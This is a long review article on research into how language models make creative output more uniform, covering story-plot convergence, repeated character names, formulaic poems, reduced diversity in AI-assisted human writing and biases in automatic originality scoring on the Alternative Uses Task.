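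Readers then received a reference story and two others written to the same prompt, and chose which of the two was closer to the reference. This is easier than rating diversity on a scale, because the reader does not need a standard for how different two stories ought to be. One reader in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 such triplets, and they agreed on 86.

| Reference story by | Candidates by | Triplets | Judged closer |
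|---|---|---|---|
| a model | a person, a different model | 28 | the different model (91.1%) |
| a model | a person, the same model | 7 | the same model (100%) |
| a model | the same model, a different model | 18 | the same model (88.9%) |
| a person | another person, a model | 11 | the model (72.7%) |

The percentages are shares of judgments, two per triplet. The 91.1% is 51 of 56 judgments, which is strong evidence even from a small sample. Readers who see the stories side by side and know what to compare can tell that models' plots resemble each other.

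The 72.7% figure is much weaker evidence. The two readers agreed on all eleven triplets and chose the model's story in eight. If there were no real difference, they would still choose the model's story in eight or more triplets about 11% of the time.

D K and Hatzel suggest that large models converge on a kind of average story, which would help explain why a person's story can be closer to a model's than to another person's. Three houses at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 metres are 100 metres from each other but only 58 metres from the centre. Similarly, a model that always writes the central story will be fairly close to each human story, while the human stories remain far apart. A reader who compares one model story with one human story would then find nothing wrong with the model's, except perhaps that it is a little ordinary.

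### Fifty thousand comparisons

A hundred triplets are too few to compare individual models, so D K and Hatzel automated the task. In their main method, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and an embedding model turned the summary into numbers. The method then chose the candidate whose embedding was closer to that of the third story. Its choices matched the human judgments 82% of the time, nearly as often as the two readers agreed with each other.

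Across 53,240 triplets, stories by models were closer to a human story than to another model's in 9.2% to 16.8% of cases. D K and Hatzel also calculated a self-similarity score, which is how often the candidate from the same source as the reference was the closer of the two. A score of 50% would mean that sharing a source made no difference. Most of the large and mid-sized models scored between 80% and 90%, though Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9%. Human writers scored 30.8%.

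The human score depends on which models supply the other candidates, because a human candidate always competes with a model's story. D K and Hatzel also used GPT-5 as a judge and kept only its most confident decisions. Human self-similarity was then 6.8% when the other candidates came from the large commercial models, 21.6% with the mid-sized open models and 50.0% with the small Olmo models. The human stories were the same each time and only the closeness of the models' stories to them changed, so these figures do not measure how varied the human stories are. The judge's prompt also asked about setting, tone and style, which the human readers had to ignore.

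Of the three Olmo copies, the one with only supervised fine-tuning had the lowest self-similarity of all ten models, at 62.6%. Stories from the copies taken after DPO and after reinforcement learning were more alike, both within each copy and between the two. Karouzos and colleagues also measured a loss of diversity during DPO in the same family, and *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that continuations of existing stories became more uniform at each stage. D K and Hatzel could not include the base model because its stories were incoherent, so their comparison does not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

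In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in much longer stories, averaging about 4,750 words. They collected 10,272 published human stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five other models. A language model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the protagonist's own choice resolves the plot. Even without the questions about style, a classifier separated human stories from models' stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The models' stories clustered together, with tidy single plots and openly stated themes, while the human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

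The average human story also had a rarer combination of choices, at the 71st percentile compared with the 49th for models. Part of this gap may come from the study's design. Models wrote five of every six stories in the collection, so their choices largely determined what counted as common. The human authors also invented their stories freely, while the models worked from a summary that may have left out the strangest parts. Still, the result supports the smaller study's main point that models' stories resemble each other in more than wording.

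### Remedies that did not change the plots

D K and Hatzel had a group of models take turns writing stories for each prompt. At each turn, they showed the model all the stories the group had already written for that prompt and asked for a new one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained far closer to each other than to human stories.

In NoveltyBench, a similar request raised three models to roughly the human level of variety. The two results are compatible because NoveltyBench counts different answers, often short ones, while the triplets measure relative closeness. Ten stories can have ten different plots and still have more in common with each other than with anything a person wrote. The triplets could also miss a real improvement. If every model's stories moved twice as far apart but the human stories remained farther away still, the triplet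 results would not change.

Changing the sampling settings helped even less. In a comparison of the Olmo copies, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the self-similarity of the supervised-only copy from 99.2% to 76.9% but hardly changed that of the preference-tuned copies. D K and Hatzel used their least accurate automatic judge for these tests, a small model that matched human judgments 77% of the time.

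Training for variety might do better, but the reward would have to account for plot, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's DivLM reward does not.

### What replaces a banned name

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested forbidding the name Elias, an obvious remedy for its overuse, with 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. The models received either five pictures or a list of what they showed, and each story had to include those items in a fixed order.

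They measured repetition with a collision probability, here the chance that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. If name i belongs to c_i of the N named characters, the probability is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The average was 7.3% when models named characters freely. The researchers then gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. For each of five models, the table shows the most common name in about 200 stories and the number of characters who had it.

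| Model | Before the ban | After the ban | Chance of a shared name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) | 18.8% → 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) | 15.1% → 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) | 9.1% → 3.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) | 3.2% → 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | Zorvath (78) | 2.8% → 8.1% |

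Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because reducing repetition in one place increases it in another. They split the probability of repetition into a part from names that were already common for the model and a part from new names. For the 19 models that regularly name their characters, the ban cut the first part from 7.0% to 0.2% and raised the second from 0.2% to 1.4%. Total repetition still fell by more than three quarters, so "displacement" describes only part of what happened. Llama, the exception, had rarely named characters until it received a list of names to avoid.

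The replacement names were also stranger. In English, the share of characters with a name from the American civil register fell from 52% to 20%. A reader who sees the name Zorvath in one story may think it inventive, but it appears 78 times in Llama's stories. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models.

Their own method first has the model write the story with blanks in place of the names. The model then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, and a program picks one set while keeping a running count of the names already used. The strictest version reduced the chance of a shared name by 95%, to 0.4%. The blanks and the five proposals reduced it by 89% without the count. The count mattered most for the most repetitive models. Without it, Elara remained the most common name in one Qwen model's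 stories throughout the run.

Readers barely noticed the 95% fall in repetition. Three people, including an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. When one story had ordinary names and the other came from the strict method, they found the strict method's names more natural in six pairs and the ordinary names more natural in two, and they called four pairs a tie. They found the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten pairs they decided. With so few pairs, both results could easily be chance. The fall in repetition should also be hard to see in this test, because readers saw only one story from each method at a time and the overuse of Elara becomes visible only across many stories.

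The stories had new names, but their plots were not new. With a moderate version of the method, the average similarity between the stories' embeddings fell by only 0.013, from about 0.27. When the researchers removed the five pictures, the stories became more alike, and an instruction to avoid clichés made almost no difference.

The names that repeat also differ by language. In French stories, 16.6% of named characters were called Leo. It is the most common name in the French birth register too, but accounts for only 0.7% of births. The 50 most common character names in any two languages overlapped little, so a ban list written for English would miss most of the common names in other languages.

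### A million poems

Poems are shorter than stories and often follow fixed forms, which makes them easier to compare in bulk. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a request for every combination. They gave every request to each of 16 open models, which produced about 1.1 million poems. Because the requests varied in wording, topic and form, repetition across the poems cannot simply come from one vague prompt, as it might with "Write a story".

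Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were specific to one family of models. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma models and in at most 2% of those by any other model. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about prison, an Olmo model opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and a much smaller Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

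The models also repeated some rhymes much more than others. The most common 1% of a model's rhyming pairs accounted for 30.7% to 49.8% of all the rhymes it used, compared with 11.9% in 1,442 published human poems. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the top 1% tends to account for a larger share in a larger collection. If every rhyme in a small collection occurred only once, for example, the top 1% would account for just 1%. Matthews and Hamilton also note that the human poems differ from the models' in their mix of forms and topics, and that published poets are probably unusually inventive.

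The models could produce other rhymes. Even the least varied model used 3,794 different rhyming words in nearby lines, and the most varied used 6,929. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable, which fits the evidence from verbalized sampling that tuning reduces the variety in a model's usual outputs without removing all the variety it can produce. However, the large number of rare words may be partly due to the 248 topics. Asking for a poem about an unusual subject leads to unusual words, which doesn't show that the model would use them if no subject were given.

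Matthews and Hamilton remark that such poems can look unique to the people who request them. They did not test this with readers, but it is plausible. The Ministral models' stock opening is one of the most frequent in the study, yet someone who read three random poems would have only about an 8% chance of seeing it at least twice. With ten poems, the chance would be about 52%.

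## Writers given story ideas by a model

Stories that models write alone repeat a small stock of names, settings and plots. Many people take only an idea from a model and write the text themselves, which might restore variety, since each writer has their own words and tastes. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people in the United Kingdom, recruited online regardless of writing experience.

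Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to work alone, 100 to have the option of one idea from GPT-4, and 98 to have the option of up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence story summary, and GPT-4 received the same prompt every time for a given topic. Writers could not paste the ideas into their stories. About 88% of those who had the option asked for at least one idea.

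Another 600 people then rated the stories. Each person read six stories one at a time, two on each topic, without knowing that some writers had used a model. Each story received about twelve ratings.

### Better stories

The novelty score is the average of three ratings from 1 to 9, for how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score combines ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so.

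| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |

The percentages are relative to the average rating of stories by people who worked alone. Readers also found the stories in the five-idea group better written, more enjoyable and less boring, though no funnier. However, the writers rated their own stories about the same with or without access to ideas.

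The least creative writers gained the most from the model's ideas. Before writing, everyone had listed ten words as different from each other as possible, and a program scored how far apart the words' meanings were. Among people with low scores, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, which brought them up to the level of people with high scores. People with high scores received good ratings in every group and gained little.

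### What the similarity percentages mean

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser computed an embedding e for each story and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in the same group. For story i in a group of n, the score is

$$s_i = 100\cdot\cos\Big(e_i,\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_j\Big)$$

A higher score means the story is closer to the centre of its group. Access to one idea raised the average score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser also express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, by dividing them by 8.10 points, the range of scores among people who worked alone. These percentages do not mean that the stories became 10.7% more similar, or that 10.7% of them repeated another story. Novelty among less creative writers also rose by 10.7%, but the match is a coincidence. The range depends on two stories, the most typical and the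 least typical. A larger group would probably have a wider range, which would make the same increase a smaller percentage.

Comparing each story with an average also makes differences look smaller than comparing pairs of stories would. In a large group, the average cosine in the formula is roughly the square root of the mean similarity between two stories. If the score started at 90, a rise of 0.87 points would mean that pairwise similarity rose from 81 to about 82.6. Each group also mixed three topics, so most of the stories in the average were about a different adventure from the story being compared. If the ideas mainly made stories on the same topic more alike, this measure would understate the effect. Still, the change is modest, and a chart in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that compares four such studies describes this one's increase as slight.

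Embeddings reflect style as well as plot, so the stories could have become more similar partly because they were all better written. But the writers clearly used the ideas. Their stories' similarity to GPT-4's first suggestion was over four points higher than the average of 82.85 between unaided stories and a random suggestion on the same topic. Nobody counted the plots, so the study does not establish how many writers told the same story.

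### Two sea stories per reader

The evaluators could have rated every story correctly without being able to notice the loss of diversity. Suppose that a fifth of the sea stories by writers with access to ideas had the same plot. Each evaluator read two sea stories, and there was about a 46% chance that both came from such writers. The chance that both also had the shared plot would then be 0.46 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 1.8%. Only about 11 of the 600 evaluators would have seen the plot twice, and they answered questions about each story separately.

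The novelty score included a rating of how rare a story seemed, but readers could only compare it with stories they remembered. A plot that is rare among the books someone has read can still be common among stories written with the same model. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using the model while the stories as a group become less varied.

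Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how this loss grows. If a share x of people use the model, the average difference between two randomly chosen works is

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{alone}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x)\,D_{\text{mixed}}$$

The three D terms on the right are the average differences between two unaided works, between two works made with the model, and between one of each. If the first and third are 1 and the second is 0.8, diversity is 0.998 when a tenth of people use the model, 0.95 when half do, and 0.8 when everyone does. The early users barely reduce the group's diversity, so a writer who sees plenty of variety at that stage may be right.

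A few users could increase diversity, because the mixed term can be greater than 1 if the model leads people towards stories that unaided writers seldom tell. Doshi and Hauser compared stories only within each group, so their result does not rule this out.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect with 3–5 sentence stories and scientific hypotheses, such as reasons why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Diversity generally fell as more people used the same model, while average quality rose. Diversity fell most when the final text was the model's own answer, and less when a person edited the model's draft or the model edited a person's. Letting people work through ideas with the model in smaller steps also preserved more diversity, as did using a mixture of models and personas.

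### Nineteen studies together

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and also found that AI use made work more similar, a small but statistically significant effect. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect size as d = 0.334, meaning AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would be more similar to its peers than a random unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain the finding.

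The effect was stronger when people had to produce ideas within constraints, such as ways to improve public transport, than in open-ended brainstorming tests. One likely reason is that a narrow problem has fewer obvious solutions, and people rely more on the model's suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the analysis found no strong evidence that the effect differed between brainstorming, writing and visual art.

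De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that published essays and artworks have become more uniform. Both findings come from small groups of studies and are tentative.

An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a loss of diversity more than twice as large as the one de Rooij and Biskjaer estimated. It reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced more creative work than people who worked alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, but the diversity of their ideas was lower by 0.86. The choice of studies may explain much of the gap between the two analyses, since the effect varies by task.

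### Base model or tuned model

Doshi and Hauser used only GPT-4, a tuned model, so their experiment cannot show whether tuning caused the stories to converge. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared a base model with a tuned one. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

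Writers used both models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models wrote about a third of the final text. Another model then summarised each essay as a list of key points. The similarity scores in the table measure, from 0 to 1, how much text two lists or two suggestions share.

| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points across essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
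| Unique key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Unique five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Similarity of the five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The differences between essays written with the base model and those written alone were small and not statistically significant. Essays written with the tuned model were more alike on every measure. The share of unique key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but essays written with the tuned model had the lowest share at all four thresholds that Padmakumar and He tried.

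The differences are small in absolute terms, and the test for similarity across essays may overstate how certain they are. It treats each essay's score as independent, although every score depends on the same set of essays. The result for unique key points is more secure because Padmakumar and He used a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those that arise when the group labels are shuffled at random.

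Tuning is therefore a plausible cause, but preference tuning may not be solely responsible. InstructGPT's training also included supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity. Comparing only the first and last models cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

Padmakumar and He traced the loss of diversity to the text that InstructGPT supplied. The points and phrases that people wrote themselves were about equally varied with either model. This seems to conflict with the short-story experiment, in which people wrote every sentence themselves and the stories still became more alike. The timing of the help may explain the difference. An essay writer who accepts a suggested sentence can still choose the next argument, whereas an idea for a whole story influences everything that follows.

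### Paying people to be original

Participants in such experiments have little reason to avoid an obvious idea, so Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, offered some of them a bonus for originality. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the people in each experiment could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Among those with AI and those without, half expected a bonus if their work was among the most original, and the other half expected one for good technical quality.

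Most people with access to AI asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). These first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then revised the drafts heavily. The table shows how much higher the average cosine similarity was than among people who wrote without AI for the same kind of bonus, as measured by one of the study's seven embedding models.

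| | First AI drafts | Final texts | Share of the excess remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, bonus for quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Stories, bonus for originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Pitches, bonus for quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |
| Pitches, bonus for originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |

Offering writers a bonus for originality made AI-assisted pitches significantly more diverse, as measured by six of the seven embedding models. With the model used in the table, the bonus removed an estimated 74% of AI's effect on similarity (95% confidence interval 39% to 109%). For stories, the estimate was 30%, but the interval ran from −55% to 115%, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped at all. Unlike the quality bonus, the originality bonus was competitive, so competition itself may have contributed to the effect.

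The final AI-assisted stories were no longer more alike than the unaided ones on measures of shared wording, but they still were when measured with most of the embedding models. Jo and Raghavan interpret this to mean that people varied the phrasing while the narrative structure and style remained more uniform.

People who expected a bonus for originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. In the story experiment, the stories of those who kept little AI text were about as diverse as stories written without AI. Keeping less text may not have been the cause, because people chose how much to keep. Technical quality was slightly lower with the originality bonus, but the pitches were still more diverse when Jo and Raghavan compared only those with the same quality score.

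Some people who kept most of the AI's text still said they had adapted it to their own voice. A writer who has spent twenty minutes revising a draft remembers the changes but doesn't see the other drafts that began the same way.

### Rewriting without new ideas

A model can also make texts more uniform without suggesting any ideas. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, scored the complexity of the writing in more than 880,000 texts and measured how widely the scores varied. Its main result is a fall in the variance of complexity, which can happen without texts becoming simpler. The press summary in Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) instead describes a fall in complexity itself.

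After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, this variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The amount of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. These trends alone cannot prove that AI caused the decline.

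In a more direct, controlled test, Sourati and colleagues had three models polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell in most cases, by as much as half when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. It rose in one of the twelve main comparisons, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning. Across all the rewritten datasets, 87% of the similarity scores between an original and its new version were above 0.95. A score of 0.95 indicates less similarity than it seems to, because unaided stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, scored about 0.83 against an idea their writers had never seen. Still, a model that rewrites a finished story has little opportunity to replace its plot.

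The opposite may happen when a model contributes ideas. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, which covers 372,793 essays at four American universities, proposes that models can make vocabulary more varied while the ideas converge. An admissions officer who judged the range of ideas by the range of words would then overestimate it, whereas judging Sourati and colleagues' rewritten stories by their style would lead to an underestimate.

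## Uses for everyday objects: original answers that overlap

Stories and essays combine ideas with a lot of prose, so it is hard to tell whether two of them are alike in content or only in style. Psychologists have a simpler test of creativity, the Alternative Uses Task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick or a fork, usually in a few words. Language models do well on this task when researchers score each answer separately, but different models tend to give similar answers.

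### How an answer gets its score

Psychologists traditionally measure how many uses someone lists (fluency), how many kinds of use the list covers (flexibility), how detailed the uses are (elaboration) and how original they are. Comparisons between people and models mostly concern originality. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which at least two trained raters score each answer from 1 to 5 based on how uncommon it is among the answers collected, how far it is from ordinary thinking and how clever it is. This is slow and expensive, and raters get tired and have their own tastes.

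Semantic distance is a cheap substitute. A program computes an embedding e for the object and another for the answer, and the score is

$$1-\cos(e_{\text{object}},\,e_{\text{answer}})$$

For example, someone might suggest using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog to chase. The embeddings of the object and the answer are at an angle of 68 degrees, whose cosine is 0.37, so the answer scores 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. The formula measures only how unrelated the words are, so a nonsensical answer can score as well as a clever one.

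Trained scorers are language models fine-tuned on human-rated answers. OCSAI is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 27,217 answers, and CLAUS is another model fine-tuned on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Their scores agree with human ratings more closely than semantic distance does. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* reports that scores from OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4 correlated with human ratings at 0.46 to 0.66 on about 50,000 German answers.

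All this software scores each answer separately, regardless of how many others gave it. One student in Domanti and colleagues' study suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants. If every chatbot suggested the same thing, each would get the same score as that student. Human raters who read the whole collection can at least notice that an idea keeps coming up.

### Seven models and 102 people

Early comparisons measured only how original each answer was. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found that GPT-4's uses for a fork and a rope had higher semantic distance than people's, even with about seven answers each. People's uses for a fork scored about as high as GPT-4's uses for a rope, so the object mattered nearly as much as who was answering.

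In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) also measured how much different models' answers overlap. They tested 22 models and 102 people recruited online. The objects in the Alternative Uses Task were a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. A second test, similar to the one Doshi and Hauser gave their writers, asked for ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The third, Forward Flow, asked for a chain of up to 20 words, where each is the next word that comes to mind. Duke University gives an example in *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* that begins with fire, candle, wax, hair, comb, honey and bee.

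For their main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used seven models from seven developers, because models from the same developer may share training data. They calculated originality from distances between word embeddings. To measure variability, they joined each participant's answers to a prompt into one text, computed its embedding, and measured the distance between the embeddings for each pair of participants. A distance of 0 means the two texts are the same.

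| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between lists, models | Distance between lists, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On the Alternative Uses Task, models scored only 0.1 standard deviations higher than people on originality, but 2.2 standard deviations lower on variability. If the scores are normally distributed, a random model would score higher on originality than a random person about 53% of the time, and two models' lists would be more alike than two people's about 94% of the time.

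The seven models form only 21 pairs per object, and each model is in six of them, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the result is. But the gap is large and appears on all three creativity tests. Wenger and Kenett compared only answers from different models, so their measure, unlike NoveltyBench, does not penalise a model for repeating an answer. Their result implies that asking several chatbots for ideas yields less variety than asking several people.

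### Is it only the format?

Similar phrasing may explain only a small part of the similarity between models' answers. In an early version of the prompt, Wenger and Kenett asked for short sentences or phrases and gave examples, and the models wrote longer answers than people did. The version used for the table above allowed single words and gave no examples, which brought the models' answers closer to people's in length. The average distance between models' lists rose only from 0.427 to 0.459.

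When the researchers then kept only the one-word uses, the average distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The gap shrank by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142. Removing the longer answers also removes ideas and shortens the lists, so this does not prove that format caused half of the original gap. The test with ten unrelated words is a cleaner check because everyone gives the same number of single words. The gap there was 0.154, so some of the overlap must be in content.

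Format also affected originality. The models scored 0.744 with the early prompt and 0.711 with the later one, while people scored 0.696. Changing how the researchers asked for the answers removed about two thirds of the models' lead.

Wenger and Kenett also tried different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request.

| Instruction | Originality | Distance between lists |
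|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Be imaginative | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Be imaginative, novel and bold, for a reward of $200 | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Be bland, generic and unoriginal | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| People, for comparison | 0.696 | 0.738 |

The strongest request for creativity closed about 42% of the gap in variability, a sizeable improvement from a change in wording alone. However, models told to be as unoriginal as possible still scored about as high as people for originality, and their answers overlapped less than usual. Either the models did not follow the instruction or semantic distance is poor at detecting blandness. In either case, a model's small lead over people on the originality score is weak evidence that its ideas are more original.

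Other remedies helped less. Raising the temperature made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish, according to Neuroscience News in *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. Models from different developers were hardly more varied as a group than models from a single developer. In a test with ten objects, the average distance was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five Llama models, though with so few models Wenger and Kenett could easily have missed a real difference.

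Some of the people recruited online might have used chatbots, so Wenger and Kenett compared the online group's answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. The earlier answers were somewhat more varied on the Alternative Uses Task and somewhat less varied on the other two tests, so the variety among people does not depend on the online group. However, the earlier participants scored higher for originality on all three tests, and the models' narrow lead in originality on the Alternative Uses Task might not hold against them.

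None of this shows that preference tuning caused the overlap, because Wenger and Kenett compared tuned models with people, not with the models' base versions. In Duke University's article, Wenger instead suggests that commercial models overlap because they all learn from the same internet data and have the same goal. If so, base models should overlap as well. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test the base and tuned versions of each model on the same objects. The other experiments on this task have the same limitation.

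### The same ideas in fewer words

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) tested the effect of style more directly by rewording models' answers. They collected answers from seven models and 30 people on a modified Alternative Uses Task, then made the models' answers less wordy while keeping the core ideas. They scored both versions with OCSAI, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools. The table gives the median differences between models and people, in standard deviations.

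| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Models' lead in originality | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Models' shortfall in variability | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Rewording removed about 45% of the models' lead in originality and about a third of their shortfall in variability. The models' style therefore made individual answers look more original, and the answers as a group look more alike, than the underlying ideas were. Both effects could come from a habit of adding detail in similar phrasing. The detail adds words that have little to do with the object, which raises an answer's semantic distance, while the similar phrasing brings the answers closer to one another.

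Style did not account for everything, since the reworded answers still scored as more original and less varied than people's. But scorers can differ widely, and a median can hide this. Domanti and colleagues compared three automatic scorers with human raters, using answers from 81 psychology students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. The task, in Italian, was to find uses for a shoe and a fork. ChatGPT gave an average of 43.8 ideas per chat and the students 15.6 per student, for 4,813 answers in total.

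Two trained raters scored all the answers without knowing where they came from. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o itself then scored each answer twice, first in full and then cut down to its core idea. Domanti and colleagues took this method from earlier work by Arora and others, who shortened a model's suggestion of filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a tiny toothpick rake to "Portable Zen Garden".

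All scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5. For each scorer, Domanti and colleagues split the students into a more creative half and a less creative half by that scorer's ratings.

| Scored by | Answers | ChatGPT | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | Full | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | Full | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
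| CLAUS | Full | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

All three automatic scorers rated ChatGPT's full answers highest, while the human raters rated the more creative students' answers highest. When the scorers received only the core ideas, they also put the more creative students first, although OCSAI's difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4o's scores changed the most. Its average score fell by 1.43 points for ChatGPT's answers and by about 0.3 points for the students' answers.

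Domanti and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, in which language models favour machine-written answers. A preference for detail explains it better, because ChatGPT's lead over the more creative students disappeared when the detail was removed. Some of that detail may deserve credit, though. The toothpick rake is part of what makes the shoe garden amusing, and the answer is less inventive without it.

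The reversal also depends on how the researchers grouped the students. They compared all of ChatGPT's answers with those of only the half of the students whom each scorer had rated highest, which gives the students an advantage. The midpoint of the two halves gives a rough average for all students' core ideas of 2.63 from OCSAI, 3.03 from CLAUS and 2.41 from ChatGPT-4o. Compared with that average, ChatGPT's core ideas are still ahead according to OCSAI, about level according to CLAUS and behind according to ChatGPT-4o. The grouping may also explain why Arora and others, who did not divide their human participants, found that OCSAI still rated three models above people after they cut answers to the core idea.

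The human ratings are not a precise standard either, because 94% of them were exactly 2. Still, OCSAI may work less well on a model's answers than on people's. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings for the students' answers, but at only 0.28 when ChatGPT's answers were included.

Repetition might be part of the reason. ChatGPT wrote about three quarters of the answers, and the raters had instructions to consider how uncommon each idea was. If the same ideas recurred across chats, the raters could have scored them lower, whereas OCSAI had no information about the other answers. Domanti and colleagues did not test this. They also did not have people score the core ideas, so their results cannot separate a human dislike of repetition from the software's tendency to score detailed answers higher.

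### Brainstorming with a person or a chatbot

The extra detail in a model's answers can also distort comparisons between working with a person and working with a chatbot. Lai, Beaty and colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot, as McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an interview with two of the researchers. They randomly assigned participants a human or chatbot partner, and partners took turns finding uses for objects and writing stories.

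The human pairs came up with about ten uses per object, and the people with a chatbot came up with about twelve. The chatbot's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's. Work done with the chatbot seemed more original at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for length. Domanti and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Tang and others, in which OCSAI rated people working with ChatGPT above human pairs. Controlling for the number of characters greatly reduced the difference.

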